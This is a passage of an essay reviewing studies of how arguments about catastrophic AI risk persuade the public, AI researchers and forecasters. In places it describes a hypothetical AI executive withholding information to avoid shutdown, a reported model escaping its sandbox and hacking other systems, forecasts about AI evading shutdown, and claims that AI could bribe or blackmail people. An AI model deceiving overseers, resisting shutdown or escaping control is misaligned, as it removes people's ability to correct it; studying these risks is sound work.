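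At least over the few minutes of an online survey, worry about extinction did not reduce worry about bias or job losses. Every group remained more concerned about immediate harms. Participants thought these harms were more likely than catastrophe and about as serious if they happened. Like the public, the AI researchers in the surveys worry most about harms that are already here.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about losing jobs to AI when the losses are predicted to come sooner. In a survey experiment in March 2024 (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*), they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that AI would cause widespread job loss by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read none of these texts. Each text described experts who expected machines to replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing. Participants given a nearer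 date were generally no more concerned than those given a later one, and no more willing to support retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Reading any of the three texts raised concern about unemployment compared with reading none, but it did not change people's views on policy (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025).

Even the nearest date, less than two years away, made little difference. Participants may not have believed it, since someone who had not seen a colleague replaced could treat 2026 as just another forecast. Or they may have already expected automation and decided how they felt about it. Either way, the result matches the climate research, which found that telling people a problem is near does not reliably make them want to do more about it.

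*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a smaller, rougher poll by AI Impacts. About 570 Americans gave their p(doom), saw one of eleven arguments about AI risk, and then gave their p(doom) again. In the main round, 65% gave the same answer as before, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3%. The arguments that raised it most described ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people building dangerous tools or events moving too fast to manage. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent did less well, and the argument from expert opinion did worst. This may be because it included a figure of about 5%, which was lower than many respondents' own.

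That ranking is weak support for the idea that familiar, concrete dangers are more persuasive, because a control argument also ranked high. The control text said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, but AI Impacts presented it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it came third from last at raising estimates. People also moved their answers much more on a slider than in a text box, partly because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. In an early round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. With that much noise, a difference between two real arguments in a poll of this size is very little evidence that one is more persuasive.

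Emotion had a clearer effect in a student experiment by Johanna, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*. She assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risk, a hopeful one that stressed efforts to reduce the risk, a mixture of the two, or none. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers also found it less credible, which weakened its effect. Support for federal regulation rose after all three articles and was highest after the hopeful one, although the differences between the articles were not significant. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

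Fear increased the sense of danger, but support for regulation seemed to depend at least as much on believing it would work as on fear. However, Johanna used only one article for each emotion, so another difference between the texts could have produced the results. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to be cautious.

Advocacy groups have made stronger claims for messages about near, concrete risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Even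 among 18- to 24-year-olds, the group least resistant to such messages, existential risk ranked fourth of six themes.

The study's method forces a ranking, so it shows which messages people prefer, not how far any message changed their beliefs. There was no control group, and the question was about taking action, such as signing a petition. Someone might say a message about children would make them more likely to contact their representative and still think extinction is a real possibility. One result also counts against vividness as a remedy. The message that most lowered the mental health scores was a brief story about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Plain statements about risks to jobs and children did better than vivid storytelling.

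In July and August 2026, the polling firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most effective case for safety rules led from present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, to an emerging one, an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox" (a sealed test environment) and hacked others, and only then to catastrophe. This order worked with men and women of both political leanings, which is useful to campaigners. But the firm had no control group, and the dials recorded approval while people listened, so the results can't show whether anyone came to think a catastrophe more likely.

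## Interviews, readings and talks as tests of persuasion

Nearly all the experiments on distance, detail and fear used members of the public. To learn whether the arguments about catastrophic AI risk persuade the people who build AI, researchers have to present the arguments to them and see what changes. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, tried this by interviewing 97 AI researchers in early 2022 and writing to most of them again about five months later (Gates 2022, *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*).

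### The interviews

Gates emailed researchers without an introduction and interviewed 97 of them by video for 40 to 60 minutes each, between 2 February and 4 March 2022. Gates found 92 of them through 2021 submissions to the NeurIPS and ICML conferences and five through recommendations. Most were early in their careers, with a median age of about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. Gates left risk out of the first email so that people's existing opinions about it would not affect who accepted.

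The conversations opened with general questions about what the researchers hoped for and feared from AI, and about when, if ever, AI would be able to do every job people now do. Gates then presented two arguments, both about an imaginary AI system that runs a company.

In the misalignment argument, the owners tell the AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Engineers do not know how to turn such wishes into the mathematical goals that AI systems optimise, so the system may pursue something slightly different. In the instrumental incentives argument, the same system notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs their approval and they want a one-page memo, so it leaves some information out. Gates asked the researchers whether they found each argument valid.

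| | Misalignment | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the argument at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Answered but never accepted it | 40 | 36 |
| Gave no recorded answer | 2 | 6 |
| Rejected it at some point | 58 | 51 |

The last row overlaps with the first because some people both accepted and rejected an argument. Of the 58 who rejected the misalignment argument at some point, at most 40 never accepted it, so at least 18 accepted and rejected it in the same conversation. The analysis counted everyone who did both as accepting. At most 37 of the 97 accepted the misalignment argument without also rejecting it, and at most 40 did the same with the instrumental incentives argument.

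People who rejected the misalignment argument often expected engineers to solve the problem during normal AI development, or companies to test their systems and fix them before release. Some thought nobody would choose such a badly designed goal, or that a system need not match human intentions perfectly. Others pointed out that people are also misaligned with one another, and thought this limited how bad AI misalignment could be. The usual replies to the argument about instrumental incentives were that designers would not write a goal that rewarded such behaviour, and that people or other AI systems would supervise the system. Seventeen researchers thought deliberate misuse was the bigger problem.

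Much of this disagreement is about whether people will be able to correct their mistakes. If they can, a slightly misaligned system is an ordinary engineering fault. Gates argued in the talk that instrumental incentives undermine trial and error, because a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from correcting it. A researcher who accepts the misalignment argument but rejects instrumental incentives can therefore remain calm without being inconsistent.

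Researchers who thought such AI would never arrive were also less likely to accept either argument. Thirty people said at some point that it would never arrive, and nine of them also gave a date for it in the same conversation. Gates checked four of these nine cases, and in each the person had said "never" first. These reversals are better evidence of a change than most of what the interviews produced, because both statements were recorded, so nobody had to remember an earlier opinion. But they are about whether the technology will arrive, not whether it is dangerous.

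### The follow-up

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, chiefly to ask permission to publish their transcripts. The other 11 had already given it. The email also asked whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) reported a new action. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) called the 51% surprisingly high.

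The share of repliers reporting "a lasting effect" would be high for a single conversation if it meant that sceptics had become worried, but the detailed answers make that reading doubtful. Among the 47 repliers who had accepted the misalignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect. Among the other 35, nearly all of whom had rejected it, the figure works out at 60%. Researchers who already agreed with Gates had less to learn. The question did not ask which way beliefs had moved, so someone who came away with a better reason for dismissing the danger, or who simply went on finding the puzzle interesting, could truthfully say yes.

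The gap may also be due to chance. Two groups of this size with the same underlying rate would differ by at least this much about one time in six. The pattern was reversed for instrumental incentives, where 54% of those who had accepted the argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 47% of the rest.

During the interviews, 13 researchers said they might be interested in alignment research, which tries to prevent misalignment. Almost all of them wanted something first, such as more knowledge, a specific problem to work on or a professional incentive. Oddly, none of the 13 later reported taking a new action. The 12 people who did report one had either said no to alignment research or had no recorded answer.

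Of the 13 interested researchers, 11 answered the follow-up question, and none had acted. If they had been as likely to act as researchers overall (15%), there would still have been about a 17% chance (0.85¹¹) that none of the 11 did, so the result does not show that interest discourages action. But saying "I might be interested" did not predict who would act. Gates concedes that it is hard to know what people counted as a new action. For example, a researcher could decline to change fields and still add a discussion of safety to a paper or a course. Almost all of the 12 who acted had never heard of AI alignment before the interview, which suggests that the conversation had most effect where the ideas were new.

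At the end of the interview, Gates asked some researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 with a recorded answer, 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave an ambiguous reply. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49 (where 1 would be a perfect match), and Gates recommends the question as a quick test of whether a conversation has worked. But both answers are the same person's opinion of the same conversation, given to the same interviewer, so a generous person would tend to say yes both times. Of the 19 who said no and replied to the follow-up, 37% nonetheless reported a lasting effect, so for them, at least, "lasting effect" must have meant something less than a change of mind.

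### Why the 51% is hard to interpret

Gates tended not to ask interviewees whether they had changed their minds if they were frustrated or seemed very unlikely to have done so. The 24 who said yes are 41% of those with an answer but 25% of all 97, and the true share is probably between the two. The question about alignment research had the same problem, because Gates often skipped it with people who had rejected the arguments.

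The person who labelled most of the transcripts could see each researcher's whole interview, so a researcher's general attitude may have influenced the labels for ambiguous answers. Gates did not check all the labels. Gates also compared dozens of pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the patterns will be due to chance.

The biggest weakness is the lack of a control group. Between the interviews and the follow-up, AI companies released several striking new models, including DeepMind's Gato, which could play Atari games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. Russia had also invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and some researchers brought up the war. The researchers' views of AI might have shifted by July without any interview. Gates could have separated these influences by talking to half the researchers about something else for an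 hour, or by recording everyone's p(doom) at the start and asking for it again in July. Without either, the 51% is only the share of researchers who credit the interview with some effect.

The interviewer may have mattered as much as the two arguments. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compares the work to therapy and suggests that the relationship between interviewer and subject affects how open the conversation is, however strong the arguments are. Gates says that friendliness, familiarity with AI and a Stanford post probably helped, among other things.

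### Later conversations

The interviews took place in 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some researchers told Gates that they would need to see misalignment or instrumental incentives in existing systems before they worked on the problem. Builders now have examples, such as the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. It has also become harder to doubt that highly capable AI will ever exist. Both changes might make the same script more persuasive today, although risk estimates in the AI Impacts surveys did not rise after ChatGPT's release.

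Field's 2025 survey questioned a different group of people, so the closest thing to a repetition came from Arkose, a non-profit that Gates founded. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held one-to-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals, averaging 37 minutes, in which they explained catastrophic risks and suggested research topics, jobs and funding. Straight afterwards, 52% of participants filled in a feedback form, and 78% of these said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call.

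These participants had already shown more interest than Gates's interviewees. Only 2.3% of the professionals Arkose approached responded, and for much of its outreach Arkose had picked the authors it thought most likely to benefit. Its question also measured how fast people were moving towards safety work, not whether they now believed something they had previously doubted. Arkose sent another form after six months and reported that professionals had taken various concrete steps, but did not publish its full analysis. It closed in 2025 for lack of money.

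### Which texts researchers prefer

Gates and Collin Burns also tested written and recorded arguments. In the pilot study *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, they gave eight short introductions to AI safety to about 28 randomly selected authors from leading machine learning conferences. Each participant rated all eight on a seven-point scale for how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative.

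The participants' favourite was "More is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Gates's own Stanford talk and an essay by Sam Bowman, a specialist in language models, came next. Pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and by Stuart Russell followed, and then a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and a talk on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranked last. People already worried about AI generally admire the bottom three. The participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see experimental evidence, and disliked philosophical approaches and any emphasis on fear or extinction.

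Readers of the study soon objected that the ranking might have little to do with persuasion. Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about extinction and barely mention alignment, so a researcher could agree with them and carry on as before. Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly for the conclusion that participants found hardest to accept. One commenter pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have ranked first. Gates and Burns did not ask how much each text had changed the reader's mind, and Gates agreed that they had no data on researchers' views after each reading.

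Gates's talk came second, which counts somewhat against this objection, since it sets out the case for extinction risk at length. But the participants probably knew that Gates was running the study and had not yet paid them. Gates replied that the participants seemed happy to criticise. Another reader suspected that the authors' reputations drove the ratings, because people call an argument speculative from a stranger but insightful from someone they respect. Researchers could test this by swapping the names on the texts, but Gates said that they probably lacked the time and money.

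Two commenters had a more basic disagreement about whether advocates should choose arguments this way at all. One had suggested starting with uncontroversial ideas that would lead researchers towards the conclusion on their own. The other was alarmed, because a technique that makes people receptive works just as well for a false conclusion as for a true one. Advocates who keep whatever persuades will end up with persuasive arguments whether or not AI is dangerous. The first replied that he had not suggested saying anything untrue and would be happy for sceptics to use the same approach on him. He expected the truest arguments to win if everybody did this, and said that people who think a topic through for themselves can still discover that the advocate was wrong.

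His reply answers the charge of dishonesty better than the worry about truth. He assumes that both sides put similar effort into persuasion. Choosing what people think about can also mislead them, even if every statement is accurate. A builder who reads five essays that an advocate selected from fifty has seen one-sided evidence, and would be sensible to ask what the best opposing essays are.

### A hundred conversations with academics

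Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, reached similar conclusions about presentation by trial and error. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on between 100 and 200 encounters, mostly with doctoral students, ranging from brief chats beside a conference poster to invited talks. People were more open than he had expected, but they took him less seriously if he began with extinction. He did better when he started with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding or controlling a powerful system, and the conversation often turned to extinction after half an hour.

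Many academics strongly felt that AI is just a tool, and worried more about people using it to do harm than about AI with goals of its own. Senior researchers were the most dismissive. Hobbhahn suggests this was because their status depends on their present field, they had little reason to defer to a student, and they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. But he had spoken to only a handful of professors, and Gates's data suggest the opposite. The interviewees who accepted both arguments had, on average, a higher h-index, a measure of a researcher's publications and citations.

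Hobbhahn found that people who agreed with him rarely did anything differently, even when they thought the problem was serious and knew how they could contribute. Doctoral students need publications, and many saw a move into AI safety as a threat to their careers. Some preferred to redescribe their existing research as safety work, as he admits he once did. He knows of people who entered the field because of conversations with him, but he stopped trying to convert people and began explaining why some researchers were worried. He found that this made the discussions more collaborative.

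He also noticed that the conversations had become easier over three years, and he offers several possible reasons unrelated to the strength of the case. He might have become a better speaker, gained credibility as a doctoral student or lowered his standards. His account relies on his impressions of people he was trying to interest and doesn't include a count of how many changed their minds. In a later comment he wrote that lawmakers, journalists and campaigners had since become much more receptive, but guessed that fewer than one in ten took meaningful action.

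### A public talk at Harvard

An event at Harvard in March 2026 produced the before-and-after measurements that Gates and Hobbhahn lacked. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

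*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous polls of the audience before and after the event. The polls asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded, and people chose one of seven ranges. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both polls.

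The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the shift. The middle ranges were 20 points wide, so a few people crossing a boundary moved the median a whole range.

| How much people had heard of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
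|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who had heard less beforehand changed their views more, which would make sense if the talk gave them information that the others already had. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two of the ten experts changed their answer. The event also made the audience more confident on average. Kestin and Soares treat this as a sign of real learning, although a skilful speaker can raise confidence without giving good reasons.

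The audience answered the second poll in the same hall, minutes after hearing Soares, who co-authored the study. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a speaker but does not remove it. Forty people answered only the first poll, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the remaining group would look more persuaded than the whole audience. There was no later poll, so nobody knows how many of the 29 still held their new estimate a month afterwards.

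Another audience hardly changed its mind. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, asked whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and a comment on the essay notes that 92% had said they could change their minds. The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reports that only 3% did, and the shift favoured the sceptics. The voting system failed at the end, so some people may not have voted a second time. Even so, the contrast suggests that the Harvard result was partly due to its format, in which the only guest was a worried expert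 and the moderator supplied the objections.

Neither audience resembled a group of AI builders. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book whose title predicts everyone's death, and most of its members worked outside universities or had retired. Their estimates initially averaged about 50%, compared with 16% among the AI researchers whom AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2023. "Expert level" in the Harvard poll meant familiarity with the arguments about risk, so it does not identify people who build AI.

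By Bayes' theorem, evidence about 1.3 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one would justify moving from 50.5% to 56.9%. As a rough estimate, a typical researcher who started at 5% and gave the talk the same weight would end at only about 6.4%. The talk might move a builder more if the arguments were new to them, or less if they had already considered and rejected them. We can't tell which from an audience that arrived half convinced.

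## Long debates between worried experts and sceptics

The Harvard audience heard about an hour of argument, and Gates's interviewees heard less. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had people who disagreed debate for much longer, over four months in 2022 and eight weeks in 2023. It paid the participants, and in the second project moderators had them explain the other side's case. These were good conditions for testing whether argument can close the gap between worried experts and sceptics.

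### The 2022 tournament

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate at predicting events, mostly ones less than two years away.

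Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then, so the Institute tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and who also accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, designed to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

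Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would arrive in time to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk.

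Several participants blamed the format. One had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous, and recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't remember doing so in a comment thread. The experts who stayed to the end were also unusual. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup.

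### Eight weeks on AI alone

The Institute designed its second project partly to answer such complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they differ. Twenty-two people took part over April and May 2023.

The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained the forecast well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 members of the worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The Institute asked everyone for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

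The sceptics first read a long series of essays on why this century might be decisive for AI. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views. Everyone also debated on a private forum.

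Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The worried group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end.

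Even this movement owed little to the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave the same reason from outside the debate, which was that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three halved their estimate, from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six clearly cited something they had come to understand better, which was how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

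Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, because in a survey afterwards each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them. Field had recommended starting with clear concepts, but these sceptics learned the concepts over 80 hours and stayed sceptical. However, the Institute had chosen them because they disagreed strongly and argued well, and most were generalists, so we can't tell from the project how a sceptical AI engineer would have responded.

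### Scoring a question by how far it would move someone

To find out what would change each side's mind, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants for events that could happen by 2030 and would shift their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. They turned the 33 most promising of about 250 ideas into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and set aside about an hour for each of four questions.

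A useful question has an answer the person is unsure of, and the answer has to matter to them. The researchers illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is about 20%. On average, the answer would move her by:

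0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 percentage points

Percentage points treat a move from 0.1% to 0.2% as trivial, although it doubles the risk. The Institute therefore uses a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a probability p, it is H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when a person is certain and highest at 50%. Alice's score follows in three steps:

Uncertainty now: H(0.20) = 0.500

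Average uncertainty after the answer: 0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157) = 0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435 ≈ 0.490

Share removed: (0.500 − 0.490) / 0.500 ≈ 2%

Answering this question would remove about 2% of the uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen. A question scores zero if neither answer would change the estimate. In an example on the Forecasting Research Institute's data page, Eve puts the risk at 3% whether or not a cyberattack kills or injures at least 100 people by 2030.

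Alice's 2% is typical of the worried group's scores on the better questions. Six questions had a median score of zero in both groups, including whether American economic growth would average 4% and whether AI would write hit apps and scientific review articles. The table gives each group's median score for five of the other questions.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance of the event | Worried group: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
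|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI becomes skilled at forecasting | 33% | 26% / 21% | 19% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
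| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Among the questions for 2030, each group found the one about whether people like themselves would change their minds most informative. The worried group would be influenced by changes in alignment researchers' views, and the sceptics by changes in superforecasters' views. The study's researchers suspect that this is mostly sensible, since a trusted colleague who reconsiders has probably seen something new. It also means that the median sceptic would not change their estimate at all if leading alignment researchers halved theirs.

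A second score measures whether an answer would bring two people closer together. The best question on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. One typical pair, under the aliases Blake (a sceptic at 0.2%) and Yael (worried, at 22.9%), started 22.7 percentage points apart. If the answer is yes, Yael's estimate rises much more than Blake's and the gap grows to about 30 points. If the answer is no, Yael's estimate falls and the gap shrinks to 19. Because both think "no" is likelier, the researchers expect the question to remove about 5% of the disagreement. Most of the convergence would come from the worried group lowering its estimates after an uneventful decade.

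The method depends on people knowing how they would react to an event, and there are signs that they don't. Worried participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several lowered their estimates within weeks because policymakers had started paying attention. When the group spent ten minutes on what they would think if AI killed people in two escalating incidents, their median estimate of catastrophe rose to 37%. After an hour thinking about the same question, it was 17%, lower than their starting point, perhaps because some expected such incidents to provoke a strong response. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts ("if this happens, how likely is that?") among the challenges that remain even for AI systems that now match the best human forecasters.

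### The next decade and the deeper disagreement

No single event before 2030 accounted for more than about a tenth of the disagreement. The two groups differed about the near future, most sharply over whether AI would soon show dangerous abilities. But the sceptics gave a slightly higher probability (90%) than the worried group (88%) that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100.

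They disagreed about what would happen after that. The worried group's median answer for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and a delay before companies used the technology widely. They also doubted that AI systems would develop goals that gave them a reason to kill everyone, and thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard. Some of the worried group replied that an AI system could hire, bribe or blackmail people to act for it, and that it could kill as a side effect of taking resources.

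The gap narrowed when the Institute asked about a wider set of disasters over a thousand years, including the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being. The worried group gave at least one of these a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. The worried group expected most of the danger before 2100 (35%, against the sceptics' 7.6%), while the sceptics expected most of it in later centuries. Several sceptics disliked being called sceptics, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

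The two groups also disagreed about how to make these forecasts. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, so they multiplied the probabilities and got a small chance of extinction. The worried group thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive alongside something more intelligent, so they multiplied those probabilities and got a small chance of survival. The result depends on which outcome is assumed to need many steps, so the arithmetic can't settle which one is the default. Sceptics pointed to humanity's long survival and to past scares such as the Y2K computer bug, while the worried group pointed to the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

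Personality may also play a part. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines. Early readers guessed that the worried group might be more open to new experiences. The project didn't test either idea.

### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had expected too little of AI, and the superforecasters much too little. This is the average probability each group had given to what actually happened:

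| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (broad academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters had predicted 2035 and the experts 2030. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is a good reason to prefer the experts on the pace of AI. But the four outcomes are not independent evidence, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have missed on all of them.

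Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too hopeful about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Neither beat simple forecasts that assumed nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Accuracy had no detectable relationship with beliefs about existential risk, so the results so far don't favour either group.

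Forecasts made since then have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI predictions in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level general AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he underestimated progress too, because his figures for the end of 2026, which assumed the existing trend would continue, were too low.

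By their own reasoning, the sceptics should have become somewhat more worried after being wrong about capability. One of their main arguments was that 2100 is too soon for an AI system able to wipe out humanity. They also gave a 30% chance of some disaster, but placed most of that risk after 2100. If AI is arriving faster than they assumed, some of that later risk belongs in this century. But their other arguments, that killing everyone is hard and that AI may never want to, don't depend on when such a system arrives.

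Whether the sceptics have changed their minds is harder to establish. Tournament participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so the Institute's check compares results from 2025 with beliefs from 2022. The 2023 collaboration did record how people expected their risk estimates to change. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that AI systems can now solve important open mathematical problems, and that they are close to the best human forecasters, which he had denied a year earlier. The sceptics had given each of the two matching questions about a one-in-five chance of resolving yes. Events may not have met the exact terms of those questions, but the sceptics' median answers implied that a yes would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.12% for mathematics and from 0.1% to 0.2% for forecasting. They could therefore be badly wrong about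 what AI would be able to do and still barely change their view of the danger. The worried group's estimate was lower if AI solved the mathematical problems.

### LeCun and Ng

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio both became publicly alarmed about AI in 2023, but LeCun did not. Fortune (2023) reported his dissent that June, around the time OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing the worst case as "lights-out for all of us".

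He has since left Meta, where he led AI research, but his view has not softened. In May 2026, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and said they were making some high school students depressed. He thinks the real danger is that people will make life-changing decisions based on exaggerated claims. Some company heads predict a collapse in white-collar work, but Fortune (2026) reported that he did not expect one any time soon.

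LeCun's technical argument, made in a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, is that language models are essentially a dead end and that the industry has bet hundreds of billions on them. He wants systems that learn from video, sound, images and scientific data to build a "world model", which predicts the results of an action and so makes planning possible. At a summit in India the same year, he doubted that superintelligence was near, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports. He had earlier said that language models were not as smart as a house cat and that people mistake fluency for intelligence, according to TechSpot.

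LeCun's house cat comparison is less convincing now that language models solve open problems in mathematics. He can reply that proving theorems is different from understanding the physical world, and that a system can't plan reliably there without a world model. Even if he is right, that would only delay the risk, because the usual case for catastrophe concerns a machine that plans, and LeCun wants to build one.

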